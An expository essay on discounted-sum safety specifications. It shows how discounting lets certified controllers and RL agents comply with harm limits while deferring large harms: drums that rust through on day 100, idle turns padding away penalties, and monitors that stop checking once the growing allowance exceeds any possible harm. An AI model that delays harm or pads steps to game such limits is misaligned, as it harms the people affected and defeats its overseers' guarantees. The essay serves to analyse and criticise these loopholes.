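# Discounted-sum specifications and the vanishing weight of distant harm

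## What does it mean to discount costs in a specification?

A discounted-sum specification limits the total harm a system may do over its lifetime, giving each harm less weight the later it occurs. Suppose an automated controller runs a chemical plant and makes one decision a day. Each litre of solvent that reaches the river counts as one unit of cost. The specification multiplies each day's cost by 0.9 for every day of delay, adds up the results over all future days, and requires the total to stay at or below 10. Suppose the controller stores its waste solvent in steel drums that hold until day 100, then all rust through and release 1,000 litres. The weight on day 100 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0000266, so the spill adds only 0.027 to the total. That is less than a third of one percent of the limit, and a proof that the controller complies would be correct. A controller that spilled 11 litres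 on day 0 and nothing afterwards would violate the specification.

Some vocabulary makes the example precise. A policy is a rule that chooses the system's next action from what has happened so far; packing the drums is part of one. A run is one infinite sequence of steps that the system may go through, each step carrying a cost. The discount factor, λ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which the weight of a cost shrinks for each step of delay. If a run has costs c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, its discounted sum is

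c₀ + λc₁ + λ²c₂ + λ³c₃ + …

and a discounted limit is a specification that requires this sum to stay at or below a fixed threshold. Where chance plays a part, one policy can produce many different runs, and whoever writes the limit has to say whether it applies to every run or to the average over them.

Here is a sum over five steps at λ = 0.9, for a run that costs nothing after step 4:

| Step | Cost | Weight | Cost × weight |
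|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.729 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.6561 | 1.9683 |

The discounted sum is 4.7783, compared with an undiscounted total of 6. Reversing the order of the costs, so that the 3 comes first and the 2 last, raises the discounted sum to 5.1222. A limit of 5 therefore permits the first run and forbids the second, although six litres reach the river in both.

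A steady leak of one litre a day, for ever, also has a finite discounted sum, S. Every term after the first is 0.9 times the term before it, so S = 1 + 0.9S, which gives S = 10. In general the sum is 1/(1−λ). This number is called the effective horizon, and it is roughly the number of steps after which a cost has lost most of its weight. At λ = 0.9 the horizon is ten steps. The first ten days carry about 6.5 of the 10 units of weight, and all later days share the other 3.5. At λ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps and at 0.999 it is 1,000, and in each case a cost that falls right at the horizon keeps a little over a third of its weight. Costs beyond the horizon still count, but the drums rust through ten horizons out, when a cost has almost no weight left.

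Notation differs between fields. Papers on reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy by trial and error, usually write γ for the discount factor. Many papers on automata instead divide by a number above 1, the inverse discount factor d = 1/λ, so a factor of 0.9 becomes a d of 10/9. *Exact and Approximate Determinization of Discounted-Sum Automata* (Boker and Henzinger, 2014) uses λ for the divisor, so its λ is the d of *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020). The two conventions are mathematically equivalent, but dividing can obscure how steep some of the discounting in this literature is. A d of 2 may look mild, but it halves the weight of a cost at every step and gives an effective horizon of two steps.

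### What a proof of compliance covers

Discounted limits matter more once people propose to trust a system because of a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that would give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees using three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

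Under this arrangement, the drum policy would be certified even if the world model included the chemistry of rust and predicted the exact date of the spill. The verifier would multiply the predicted 1,000 litres by 0.9¹⁰⁰, get 0.027, and issue the certificate. Neither the model nor the verifier would have made a mistake. The proof shows only that the policy meets the specification, which sets both the cost of spilled solvent and how much that cost counts at each time, so improving the model or the verifier would not fix the problem.

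A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, raised a related worry about the paper, asking whether time-bounded utility functions, which score outcomes only up to some date, also give up any guarantee about what happens afterward. They do, unless another clause of the specification covers the later period. Discounting has a similar but more gradual effect, since it steadily reduces the weight of later outcomes instead of ignoring everything after a set date. With a time bound, though, a reader can find the cut-off date in the specification.

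### Machines that add up discounted costs

To check a discounted limit by algorithm, a verifier needs the costs in a computable form. A common choice is the discounted-sum automaton, a finite-state machine that reads a sequence of events and assigns it a number. The machine begins in a starting state, and each transition takes it from one state to another when a particular event occurs. Each transition also carries a weight, and the value of a run is the discounted sum of the weights on the transitions it takes.

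Two states are enough for the drums: *intact* and *leaking*. Two events can happen on any day, an inspection or a skipped inspection. Let the machine work like this:

- From *intact*, an inspection leads back to *intact* at weight 0.
- From *intact*, a skipped inspection leads to *leaking*, also at weight 0, because the leak has only just begun.
- From *leaking*, a skipped inspection leads back to *leaking* at weight 5.
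- From *leaking*, an inspection leads to *intact* at weight 5, since the drums leak that day until the inspector mends them.

If the machine reads the sequence inspect, skip, skip, inspect, followed by inspections forever, it incurs a cost of 5 at step 2 and another 5 at step 3. At λ = 0.9, the value is 5 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.729 = 7.695.

This automaton is deterministic because each event allows only one move from each state. Suppose now that a skipped inspection may or may not start a leak, so that from *intact* the event "skip" allows a move to *leaking* or a stay in *intact*. The automaton is now nondeterministic, and the same input has three possible runs. If the leak begins at the first skip, the value is 7.695 as before. If it begins at the second, the only nonzero weight is at step 3, and the value is 3.645. If no leak begins, the value is 0. The automaton assigns no probabilities to these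 runs, so a convention has to pick one of the three values. Boker and Henzinger take the lowest, while *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* takes the highest. Multiplying every weight by −1 turns one convention into the other, but the choice matters for a limit on harm. If the branching represents things the plant might do, the cautious choice is the highest value, because the lowest reflects only the best case.

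Every ordinary nondeterministic automaton, which only accepts or rejects its input, has a deterministic equivalent. But *Determinization of Integral Discounted-Sum Automata is Decidable* (2023) notes that some nondeterministic discounted-sum automata compute functions that no deterministic one can. The paper also gives an example in which the discount factor determines whether a deterministic equivalent exists. Much of the difficulty in establishing which questions about discounted-sum automata an algorithm can decide comes from this gap between nondeterministic and deterministic automata.

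Boker and Henzinger mostly study automata that have at least one transition for every event in every state, and they rule out infinite weights because these break the decaying importance of future events. An infinite weight remains infinite after any number of multiplications by 0.9, so a specification that assigned one to a large spill would forbid it on day 100 as firmly as on day 0. But that specification would fall outside the class of automata with the best-behaved theory. Boker and Henzinger show that once infinite weights are allowed, no discount factor guarantees a deterministic equivalent.

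A single fixed discount factor is a simplification. *Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors* (2023) studies machines whose discount factor can vary, motivated by the fact that an interest rate might change from month to month.

### Where discounting came from, and what it made easy

Economists have long discounted future money. The mathematics that verification inherited owes a great deal to game theory, and in particular to Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*. In a stochastic game two players choose moves at the same time; their choices fix what one pays the other at that stage, and also the odds of which state the game moves to next. Shapley's games could stop. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, a set of lecture notes that works through the paper, writes s for the smallest chance of stopping at any stage and M for the largest possible payment. The players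 reach the second stage with probability at most 1−s, the third with probability at most (1−s)², and so on, so the expected total can never exceed

M + (1−s)M + (1−s)²M + … = M/s.

This is the effective horizon again, with 1−s in place of λ. Later payments count for less in Shapley's model because the game may be over before they fall due. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019) point out in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* that the discount rate can be read as the players' impatience or as the probability that the game stops after each stage. The arithmetic is the same either way, but under the second reading, a factor of 0.9 at the chemical plant means assuming that the plant has a one in ten chance of vanishing each day and about a one in 38,000 chance of still existing when the drums give way.

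A stochastic game with only one player is a Markov decision problem, in which a single decision-maker acts in a world with chance in it. The standard way to solve such problems is dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman set out in 1957. It uses the fact that the discounted cost of a situation equals the cost of the present step plus λ times the discounted cost of the next situation. For the steady one-litre leak, this is the equation S = 1 + 0.9S from above. An algorithm that cannot solve the equation directly can start from a guess of 0 and substitute repeatedly, which gives 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.439 and so on, approaching 10. Each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so after 66 rounds the answer is within 0.01 of 10.

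Discounting attracted people who reason about systems that never halt because it has two conveniences. The infinite sum converges, provided that no single step can cost more than some fixed amount, and an algorithm can compute the value to any desired precision with a known bound on the error. Kalogiannis derives the bound for Shapley's games, where whatever happens after the first t stages can change the expected total by at most (1−s)ᵗ × M/s. A verifier can use this bound to decide when to stop calculating, but the same bound also limits how much all later harm can add to the total. If the later stages are safe to ignore in the computation, a policy can do damage in them with almost no effect on the total.

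De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar (2003) introduced discounting as an explicit programme in system verification in *Discounting the future in systems theory*. They proposed that discounting has a natural place in engineering as well as in economics, because for a system that runs forever, a possible bug in the far future is "less troubling" than a possible bug today. They built discounted versions of the ω-regular properties, a standard class of requirements on infinite behaviour that includes "every request eventually gets an answer". They showed that the values of the discounted properties can be computed to any desired precision, and that the theory is robust, in the sense that a small change to a system can cause only a small change in its properties.

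Discounting makes a specification robust to small changes in a system's probabilities. Suppose the plant leaks one litre on any given day with probability p, independently of other days. If p is zero, the plant never leaks, but if p is one in a billion, it is certain to leak eventually. The probability that it ever leaks therefore jumps from 0 to 1 because of a difference in p that no engineer could measure. The expected discounted cost is 10p, which falls smoothly to zero as p does.

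These results are theorems, and none of them depends on whether the remark about far-off bugs, which is a judgement, is right. That remark concerns *possible bugs*, which somebody may find and fix in the meantime. Whether a harm that is certain to arrive should be discounted in the same way is partly a moral question and partly a practical one.

Later in 2003, de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues's *Model Checking Discounted Temporal Properties* extended discounting to temporal logic, the formal language verifiers use to write requirements such as "always" and "eventually". Formulas in this logic take values between 0 (false) and 1 (true). To score the claim that a system always works, they rate how well it works at each step i with a value vᵢ from 0 to 1, then take the lowest value of 1 − λⁱ(1 − vᵢ) over all steps. This score depends on the worst discounted step instead of a sum, but the weights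 shrink in the same way. A system that works perfectly until it fails completely and permanently at step n scores 1 − λⁿ. At λ = 0.9, a breakdown at step 10 gives 0.65, and one at step 100 gives 0.99997.

The paper presents this as a merit because the score measures how well a system meets its specification. The longer the system works well, the higher it scores, even if it always breaks eventually. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023) later extended the approach to several interacting agents, such as travel-booking programs competing for the last cheap tickets. In that setting, it seems natural that a goal reached late should score lower than one reached early. How long a printer works before it breaks down is also a fair measure of its quality. For the drums, the score of 0.99997 is the degree to which it is true that they never leak.

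## How far must a harm be postponed before a discounted limit permits it?

The drums in the chemical plant hold for 100 days, which is much longer than they need to. A harm H that falls at step n adds λⁿH to the discounted sum. If nothing else in the run costs anything, a limit of θ permits the harm once λⁿH is no larger than θ. Taking logarithms gives the shortest delay that suffices:

n ≥ ln(H/θ) / ln(1/λ)

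For the drums, the harm H is 1,000 litres, the limit θ is 10 and the discount factor λ is 0.9, so the deferral rule requires n to be at least 4.605/0.1054, or 43.7 days. Drums that rust through on day 44 would therefore comply. These drums last until day 100, so the plant could keep 376,000 litres in them and still comply.

For a harm of 1,000,000 and a threshold of 1, the rule gives these delays:

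| λ | Effective horizon | Delay needed | Further delay if the harm is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 132 steps | about 22 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 1,375 steps | about 229 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 13,809 steps | about 2,301 steps |

The required delay grows only with the logarithm of the harm. At λ = 0.9, a harm of a million must be postponed 132 steps and a harm of a trillion 263, so making the harm a million times worse only about doubles the delay. Raising the discount factor lengthens every delay in the table roughly in proportion to the horizon, but the limit still permits any finite harm that is postponed long enough.

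Suppose that each human death counts as one unit, the threshold is 1 and the discount factor λ is 0.99. The limit then permits the death of all eight billion people alive if they die at step 2,269 or later. Steps have no fixed length, so that could be a little over six years away for a system that makes one decision a day, or 38 minutes away for one that makes a decision every second.

Because the rule counts steps rather than hours, a system can also postpone a harm by adding needless steps. *ProCredit* (2026), which deals with training AI agents on multi-turn tasks, shows that inserting a turn multiplies everything after it by another factor of γ, whatever the inserted turn does. Among groups of attempts that had all succeeded at the same task, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit in 92 to 94% of groups at γ = 0.95, but in only 5 to 16% when the researchers recomputed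 the credit without discounting. The same discounting that lowers the credit for slow success also lowers the penalty for a delayed harm. At γ = 0.95, an agent that idles for 45 turns before a harmful one cuts that penalty to about a tenth.

Whoever writes the limit can run the rule backwards. To forbid a harm H at every step up to T, the threshold must lie below λᵀH. For a 1,000-litre spill on any day up to day 100, that means a limit under 0.027 litres, which would also forbid the plant to spill two tablespoons of solvent today. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a correction of this kind for robots. The aim there is to keep the chance of entering an unsafe state at any time in T steps below some small δ, by means of a limit on cumulative cost. Without discounting, each step gets an equal share, δ/(T+1). With discounting, an exact guarantee requires replacing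 that share by

δγᵀ(1−γ) / (1−γᵀ⁺¹).

At γ = 0.99, this is 1.7 times stricter for a 100-step task and about 2,300 times stricter for a 1,000-step task. A discounted limit can therefore cover a known period, but only by allowing almost no harm at the start of it.

### The remaining allowance

The deferral rule deals with a single harm in an otherwise clean run. When costs fall at many steps, a verifier needs a running account, and the usual one is the remaining allowance: the discounted cost, measured from the present step, that the rest of the run may still incur without breaking the limit. It starts at θ. If the allowance is g and the current step costs a, the allowance at the next step is

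g′ = d(g − a),

where d is 1/λ. The subtraction records what the system has just spent. The multiplication is there because the account now measures from one step later. A litre tomorrow weighs only λ as much as a litre today, so the unspent part of the limit covers d times as many of tomorrow's litres.

Suppose the plant, with its limit of 10 and λ = 0.9, spills two litres on day 0. Its allowance on day 1 is 8/0.9, or 8.89. If it then spills nothing, the allowance rises to 9.88 on day 2 and 10.97 on day 3, so two clean days more than make up for the spill. Any allowance the plant doesn't use grows by about 11% a day. Starting from an allowance of 10, it can leak one litre a day forever, because the growth replaces each litre leaked. If it leaks slightly less than that each day, the allowance grows without bound.

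Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026), in *Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs*, use this recurrence under the name "gap value" and show that after n steps the allowance is dⁿ times the unspent part of the limit. The same quantity appears in reinforcement learning. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) add a "remaining safety budget" to what the learning program observes at each step, and set the cost of any situation with a negative budget to infinity. The unscaled budget, which is the limit minus the discounted cost so far, diminishes as costs accumulate, as they describe. But the program observes a scaled version, which they chose because its update is the same at every step. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) gives this version as the unspent budget multiplied by γ⁻ᵗ, so it grows at every harmless step. Sootla and colleagues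 suggest that a policy can learn to act carefully at some values of the budget. By the same mechanism, it can learn that it doesn't need to be careful after a series of harmless steps.

In a more recent method, from *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) let an agent take an action only if some continuation keeps the future discounted cost within the remaining budget. They tried the method on records of ships steering through the Singapore Strait. They cap the budget at c_max/(1−γ), where c_max is the largest possible cost of a single step, because the future discounted cost can never exceed that amount. Once the budget reaches the cap, the filter removes no actions. They show that when outcomes are random, tracking the exact budget does not guarantee the limit on expected cost, so they track a modified budget. They divide only the surplus by γ, where the surplus is the budget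 beyond the lowest expected cost the agent could achieve from its current state. The surplus still grows by a factor of 1/γ each step if the agent behaves as safely as it can.

This growth eventually makes the limit irrelevant. In a system with d = 2, a threshold of 1, and at most 1,000 units of harm per step, the worst possible future has a discounted total of 1,000 + 500 + 250 + …, or 2,000. The allowance starts at 1 and doubles at each harmless step, reaching 1,024 after ten steps and 2,048 after eleven, which is more than the worst possible future can use. A monitor, meaning a program that watches the run and reports on the limit as it goes, can then correctly report permanent compliance and shut down. Even if the system does 1,000 units of harm at every step from then on, the discounted sum is 2,000/2,048, or about 0.977, which is still below the threshold.

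The chemical plant takes a little longer. If it can spill at most 1,000 litres a day, then after 66 days without a spill, no later spills can put it over its limit.

Bertrand and colleagues prove that when costs are bounded, any run whose discounted sum ends strictly below the threshold reaches a point after which no continuation could raise the sum to the threshold. Only a run whose sum exactly equals the threshold stays undecided forever. Automata theorists rely on this. *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (2021) uses finite stretches of a run to settle how its infinite sum compares with a threshold, and *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* merges all the account values beyond a cut-off into a single state, which helps to keep the automaton finite. For a limit on harm, the theorem is a drawback, because it means that nearly every compliant run reaches a point after which the limit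 forbids nothing.

Planning algorithms use the same arithmetic to set how many steps ahead they plan. For infinite discounted problems, *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets the horizon at the earliest time after which the remaining discounted cost is certain to stay below a small ε, and computes a policy only up to that time. With λ = 0.99, a maximum cost of 1,000 per step and ε = 1, the computation leaves out everything from step 1,146 onwards.

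A limit can also change during a run without discounting. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, studied this for long-run averages, starting from an example by Moshe Haviv. A system may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states. With probability one half, it enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever it does. Otherwise it has a choice, and its limit effectively tightens to 5%, so that the two cases average 12.5%. The limit can also loosen, and they warn that it may loosen unreasonably at states the system is unlikely to visit. In their examples, the limit changes because of where chance has taken the system. Under discounting, it can change without chance, because the allowance rises at every step whose cost is below (1−λ) times the current balance.

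### Harms that grow while they wait

The deferral rule assumes that a harm stays the same size however long it is postponed, but many harms grow over time. Solvent from a leaking tank, for example, spreads through the groundwater. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes how small early errors in AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own cascade into severe failures at later stages, by which time the harm is hard to trace to its source.

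If a harm grows by a fraction r at each step, delaying it by n steps multiplies its size by (1+r)ⁿ and its weight by λⁿ, so its discounted size is multiplied by [λ(1+r)]ⁿ. At λ = 0.99 and 1% growth, λ(1+r) is 0.9999. A harm delayed by 1,000 steps is then about 21,000 times larger, but its discounted size is only about 90% of what it would have been without the delay. A policy that must choose between spilling one litre now and 21,000 litres in 1,000 steps therefore gets a slightly lower discounted total by waiting.

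The outcome is very sensitive to the growth rate:

| Growth per step | Size after 1,000 steps | Discounted cost at λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.00004 |
| 0.5% | 147 | 0.006 |
| 1% | about 21,000 | 0.90 |
| 1.5% | about 2.9 million | 126 |

The break-even growth rate is 1/λ − 1 per step, or 1.01% at λ = 0.99. If a harm grows faster than this, delaying it raises its discounted cost, so the incentive to postpone it disappears. A defender of a discounted limit could therefore propose setting λ high enough that the harms they most fear grow faster than the break-even rate.

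Harms do not grow for ever, which weakens this defence. An aquifer can take up only so much solvent, and a company can lose only what it owns. When the growth stops, the original deferral rule applies again. Suppose a harm starts at one unit, grows by 1.5% a step and levels off at a million units, which it reaches around step 928. With λ = 0.99 and a limit of 10, the limit permits the harm at any step up to 475, while it is still fairly small. The limit forbids it from step 476 to step 1,145, then permits it from step 1,146 on, at its full size of a million units.

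### When waiting is the best policy

A limit may permit a harm, but a policy that gains nothing from the harm need never cause it. Often, though, designers also train or compute the policy to minimise discounted cost, which makes delaying a harm attractive in itself. Dohmen and Trivedi (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Depreciating Assets*, describe discounting as a way to express a time preference, in which an agent wants rewards sooner and bad outcomes later.

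Suppose the plant has an old tank that seeps c litres into the river every day. Replacing it would end the seepage but would spill H litres on the day of the work. The seepage is a kind of upkeep, and paying it for ever has a discounted cost of c/(1−λ). Replacing the tank today costs H. So a policy that minimises discounted cost keeps the old tank whenever

c < H(1−λ).

With H = 1,000 and λ = 0.9, the dividing line is 100 litres a day. A tank that seeps 99 litres a day has a discounted cost of 990, which is less than 1,000, so under the policy it stays in the ground. By the eleventh day, more has leaked into the river than the replacement would have spilled, and by the end of the first year the total is about 36,000 litres. The tank is never replaced, because the comparison between 990 and 1,000 is the same every day.

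If the tank does not seep but the plant must replace it some day, no replacement date is best, because each further day of waiting cuts the discounted cost of the work by a tenth. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) studies problems of this type, in which an agent must reach a target with the highest possible probability and at the least discounted cost. It includes an example with no optimal policy.

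*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the best discounted policy exists but never reaches the goal. A robot starts at position 0 on a line of positions numbered 0 to 5, and its goal is position 5. Each step moves it one position left or right, and a step from position x costs x + 1. A step left from position 0 keeps the robot where it is, at a cost of 1. Walking straight to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, after which the robot stops and incurs no further cost. Stepping left for ever costs 1 per step.

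With discounting, the endless option costs 1/(1−λ) and the walk to the goal costs

1 + 2λ + 3λ² + 4λ³ + 5λ⁴.

At λ = 0.95, staying at the wall costs 20 and walking to the goal costs 13.1, so the robot walks to the goal. At λ = 0.9, the costs are 10 and 11.4, so it stays at the wall. The two costs are equal at about λ = 0.916. For any smaller factor, the discounted optimum never reaches the goal, and its undiscounted cost is infinite. The choice also depends on where the robot starts, since at λ = 0.9 a robot placed at position 2 carries on to the goal, while one placed at position 1 turns back.

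The same numbers give an awkward result for a discounted limit. At λ = 0.9, a limit of 11 forbids the robot's walk to the goal, which has a total cost of 15, but permits the robot to incur a cost of 1 per step forever.

Georgiev and colleagues also prove that whenever a problem contains both a route to the goal and a cycle, there are some costs and some discount factor for which the optimal discounted policy never reaches the goal. Because they choose the costs in the proof, the theorem does not show how often this happens in practice. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) had already pointed out that a policy that cycles forever has a finite discounted cost, possibly below that of the best policy guaranteed to reach the goal.

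Georgiev and colleagues consider raising the discount factor, but they regard discounting as a heuristic that remains risky however close to one the factor is. Raising it works in their own example, where 0.92 is high enough. But the factor needed depends on later costs. If the last step before the goal cost 1,000 instead of 5, the robot would still stay at the wall at λ = 0.999. A designer therefore has to know how large the unavoidable costs are, and roughly when they occur, before choosing a safe factor.

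Trained systems show some evidence of the effect. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) discusses the Atari game *Skiing*, in which the player races downhill through a series of gates. Each step adds a little time and each missed gate adds a five-second penalty, but the game applies all the penalties together at the finish. A near-optimal run takes about 500 steps, random play about 1,300, and a player who dawdles about 4,500. According to the paper, an agent with too small a discount factor prefers to take longer because this delays the penalty, and the longer run then requires an even larger factor. Finishing at step 4,500 instead of step 500 cuts the weight of the penalty about 3,000-fold at a factor of 1 − 1/500, but only by about half at 1 − 1/5,000, the factor used in the paper.

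With the larger factor their agent scored −3,697, against −4,337 for an average human player. But a conventional learner with the same settings and a different training loss scored −29,751, so a large discount factor was not sufficient. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) instead attributes the difficulty of *Skiing* to the problem of identifying which early moves caused a penalty that arrives all at once at the end. That paper's agent mastered the game by training on its own estimates of what each moment contributed to later penalties. Both explanations may be right, since a late penalty is hard to trace to its cause and discounting also reduces its weight.

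This kind of delay differs from procrastination because procrastinators break their own plans. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) describes someone who has to ship a package. Shipping takes an effort of c, each day of delay brings a loss of x, and effort due today feels b times as large as the same effort due tomorrow. If (b−1)c is greater than x, this person decides each day to ship the package tomorrow, until the deadline. An agent with a constant discount factor and no deadline waits whenever x is below c(1−λ), which is the inequality for the tank. Its behavior looks the same from outside, but it planned from the first day never to ship the package.

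In the simulations in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), agents that discounted geometrically, by a constant factor per step, kept to their plans at every factor tested. One agent discounted hyperbolically, with weights that fall steeply at first and then flatten out. At each step it planned to collect an immediate reward for one more step and then leave for a delayed one, so it never left. Holding that agent to its earlier plan would make it leave, but the same remedy would not change the policy that keeps the leaking tank, because that policy already follows its earlier plan.

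### Three test harms

Three harms make it possible to compare the discounted limit with its alternatives. The discount factor is 0.99 and the limit is 10.

| Harm | Undiscounted total | Discounted sum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1,000,000 units, once, at step 5,000 | 1,000,000 | about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | permits |
| B: 1 unit every 100 steps, for ever, from step 0 | infinite | 1.58 | permits |
| C: 1,000 units at step 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | forbids |

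The limit forbids only Harm C, which has the smallest total before discounting. Harm A's discounted sum is so far below the limit that it would be lost to rounding error in an ordinary computer calculation, and the harm could occur almost 4,000 steps earlier and still comply. Harm C would comply if the system delayed it by 459 steps.

Few people would want a specification that permits A and forbids C. Harm B is harder to judge. If the units are litres of solvent and the steps are days, B is a leak of one litre every 100 days. If the river breaks down each litre within a few weeks, the solvent never builds up, and forbidding the leak would achieve little. If the solvent stays in the sediment, the total exceeds C after about 270 years and keeps growing.

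## Are there good reasons to count a later harm for less?

Defenders of discounting argue that the process may stop before the harm arrives, that forecasts get worse with distance, that somebody may notice the problem in time, and that later people may be better off. Some also hold that the present simply matters more. Discounting also makes it easier to guarantee that a program will learn a good policy, but this convenience has no bearing on how much a later harm matters. Even a sound reason for discounting may not support a discounted limit, because the limit applies one constant rate of decline to every harm at every distance.

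### The process may stop

In Shapley's games, later payments count for less because play may stop before they are due. A discount factor of 0.99 can be read the same way, as a 1% chance of ending after each step. The process then lasts 100 steps on average and has about one chance in 23,000 of reaching step 1,000.

That may be a fair description of a short task. But for a controller with an expected life of a million steps, the matching factor is 0.999999, and the verdicts change. The million units of harm at step 5,000, which counted for almost nothing at 0.99, count for about 995,000.

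It also matters what stops. If the chemical plant closes on day 50, the drums stay where they are and rust through on day 100 all the same, with nobody on site to mend them. Only an event that removed the river, or everyone who uses it, would cancel the harm. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, derive a discount for social policy from events of that kind, such as asteroid strikes, supervolcanoes and the gradual brightening of the sun. They write σₜ for the probability that humanity survives beyond time t. The hazard rate, which is the chance of extinction at time t given survival until then, is

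hₜ = 1 − σₜ/σₜ₋₁.

Each generation's well-being gets the weight σₜ, so people count equally provided that their generation comes to exist.

These weights shrink geometrically only if the hazard rate is constant and known. Suppose someone thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% a step. The chance of surviving 1,000 steps is then about 45%, nearly all of it from the lower rate. If the hazard were known to be 1%, the chance would be 0.004%. No single discount factor gives the right weights at both short and long distances.

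Chichilnisky and colleagues also assume that human action has a negligible effect on the hazard. Without that assumption, making an early end more likely would wrongly count in a policy's favour, because it would reduce the expected harm from everything due afterwards. Even with the right stopping rate, the discounted sum is only an average over possible stopping times, and all 1,000 litres still spill in every run that reaches day 100.

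### Forecasts and corrections

Henry Sidgwick, in a 1907 passage quoted by Chichilnisky and colleagues, held that when people live cannot affect the value of their happiness. He allowed one exception, that the effects of present actions on later people are more uncertain. Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit (1992), in *Against the Social Discount Rate*, replied that uncertainty is a reason to discount for improbability, which does not always increase with time. A distant harm that we can predict confidently should keep its weight.

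In a verified system, the probabilities belong in the world model. If the model gives a 30% chance that the drums will leak on day 100, the expected spill of 300 litres already reflects that uncertainty. Multiplying by 0.9¹⁰⁰ as well counts the uncertainty twice and reduces the figure to 0.008 litres.

Uncertainty about timing can even raise the discounted cost. If the drums are sure to fail, but are equally likely to fail on day 80 or day 120, the average weight is about four times the weight on day 100. This is because moving the failure 20 days earlier adds more weight than moving it 20 days later removes.

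The chance that a problem will be corrected before it does harm is a better reason to discount, and the most natural reading of the remark by de Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar about far-off bugs. If inspectors have a 5% chance each day of finding and fixing the drums, the problem survives to day 100 with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The expected spill is then 5.9 litres, which would satisfy a limit of 10 without any discounting. A constant daily chance of repair produces geometric weights, so the form of the discount is right in this case.

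But the chance of repair differs from harm to harm. If the plant buries the drums where no inspector looks, that chance is zero and the expected spill is 1,000 litres. A fixed discount factor gives the buried drums the same reduction as the inspected ones.

Some harms can be prevented only long before any damage appears. Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, describes an economy that depends on its trees. Unless it limits felling during the first N periods, the species dies out K periods later, and well-being is zero from then on. She observes that for every discount factor there are values of N and K at which the discounted optimum destroys the forest. Suppose, for illustration, that restraint lowers well-being by one unit in each of the first ten periods, and extinction lowers it by one unit in every period after it happens. At a discount factor of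 λ = 0.99, the discounted loss from restraint is larger than the discounted loss from extinction if the extinction comes 224 or more periods after the tenth.

Public rules about irreversible, hidden harms sometimes apply no discount. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the example of nuclear waste disposal, where policy requires a very small probability of rupture over the next ten thousand years. He took this to imply almost no discounting, since even a modest rate gives virtually no weight to deaths more than a few hundred years away. Like the solvent in the drums, the waste is in a container that will be out of sight when it fails.

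### Later people may be richer

Economists usually discount future goods at the rate

r = ρ + θg.

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly an extra pound loses value to people as they get richer. The remaining term, ρ, is the rate of pure time preference, which lowers the weight of later well-being only because it is later. With ρ at zero, θ at 1 and growth of 2%, a pound's worth of goods a century from now counts for about 14 pence, because the people who receive it will be about seven times richer and an extra pound will do less for them.

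This argument is sound as long as growth continues, but it doesn't give a constant rate. In DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy, the discount rate on goods falls from 4.5% a year in 2020 to 3.4% in 2100 (Barrage and Nordhaus 2023, *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*). The rate can also be negative. Chichilnisky and colleagues note that if unmanaged climate change left later people very poor, extra goods would be worth more to them than to people today, and the discount factor would be above one.

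The argument also applies to some harms and not to others. A richer town can more easily pay to clean up its river, which is a reason for a specification to discount later clean-up bills. It is much less clear that a death matters less when the person who dies is rich. Richer people usually pay more to avoid a risk of death, which raises the monetary value of a later death. A specification that counts deaths, or litres of poison in drinking water, therefore can't simply adopt a discount rate that economists worked out for consumption.

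### Pure time preference

At a pure time preference (ρ) of 2% a year, a life that begins in 35 years counts for half as much as an identical life that begins today. Chichilnisky and colleagues use this example to show what ρ means once growth and uncertainty are set aside.

The best-known rejection of discounting is in Ramsey (1928), *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, which asks how much of its income a nation should save. Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and put it down to a weak imagination. Later in the paper, he still worked out the consequences of discounting at a constant rate and explained why the rate had to be constant. If people applied a higher rate to the next fifty years than to the years after, those alive in 1928 and those alive in 2000 would disagree about how to weigh 2000 against 2050. Ramsey therefore gives a reason to make any discount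 geometric, but he gives no reason to discount at all.

In an after-dinner talk some years earlier, Ramsey had spoken as if he did discount the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) favours an explanation by the economist Ken-Ichi Akao, who thinks Ramsey was describing his personal discount rate in the talk and a public one in the paper.

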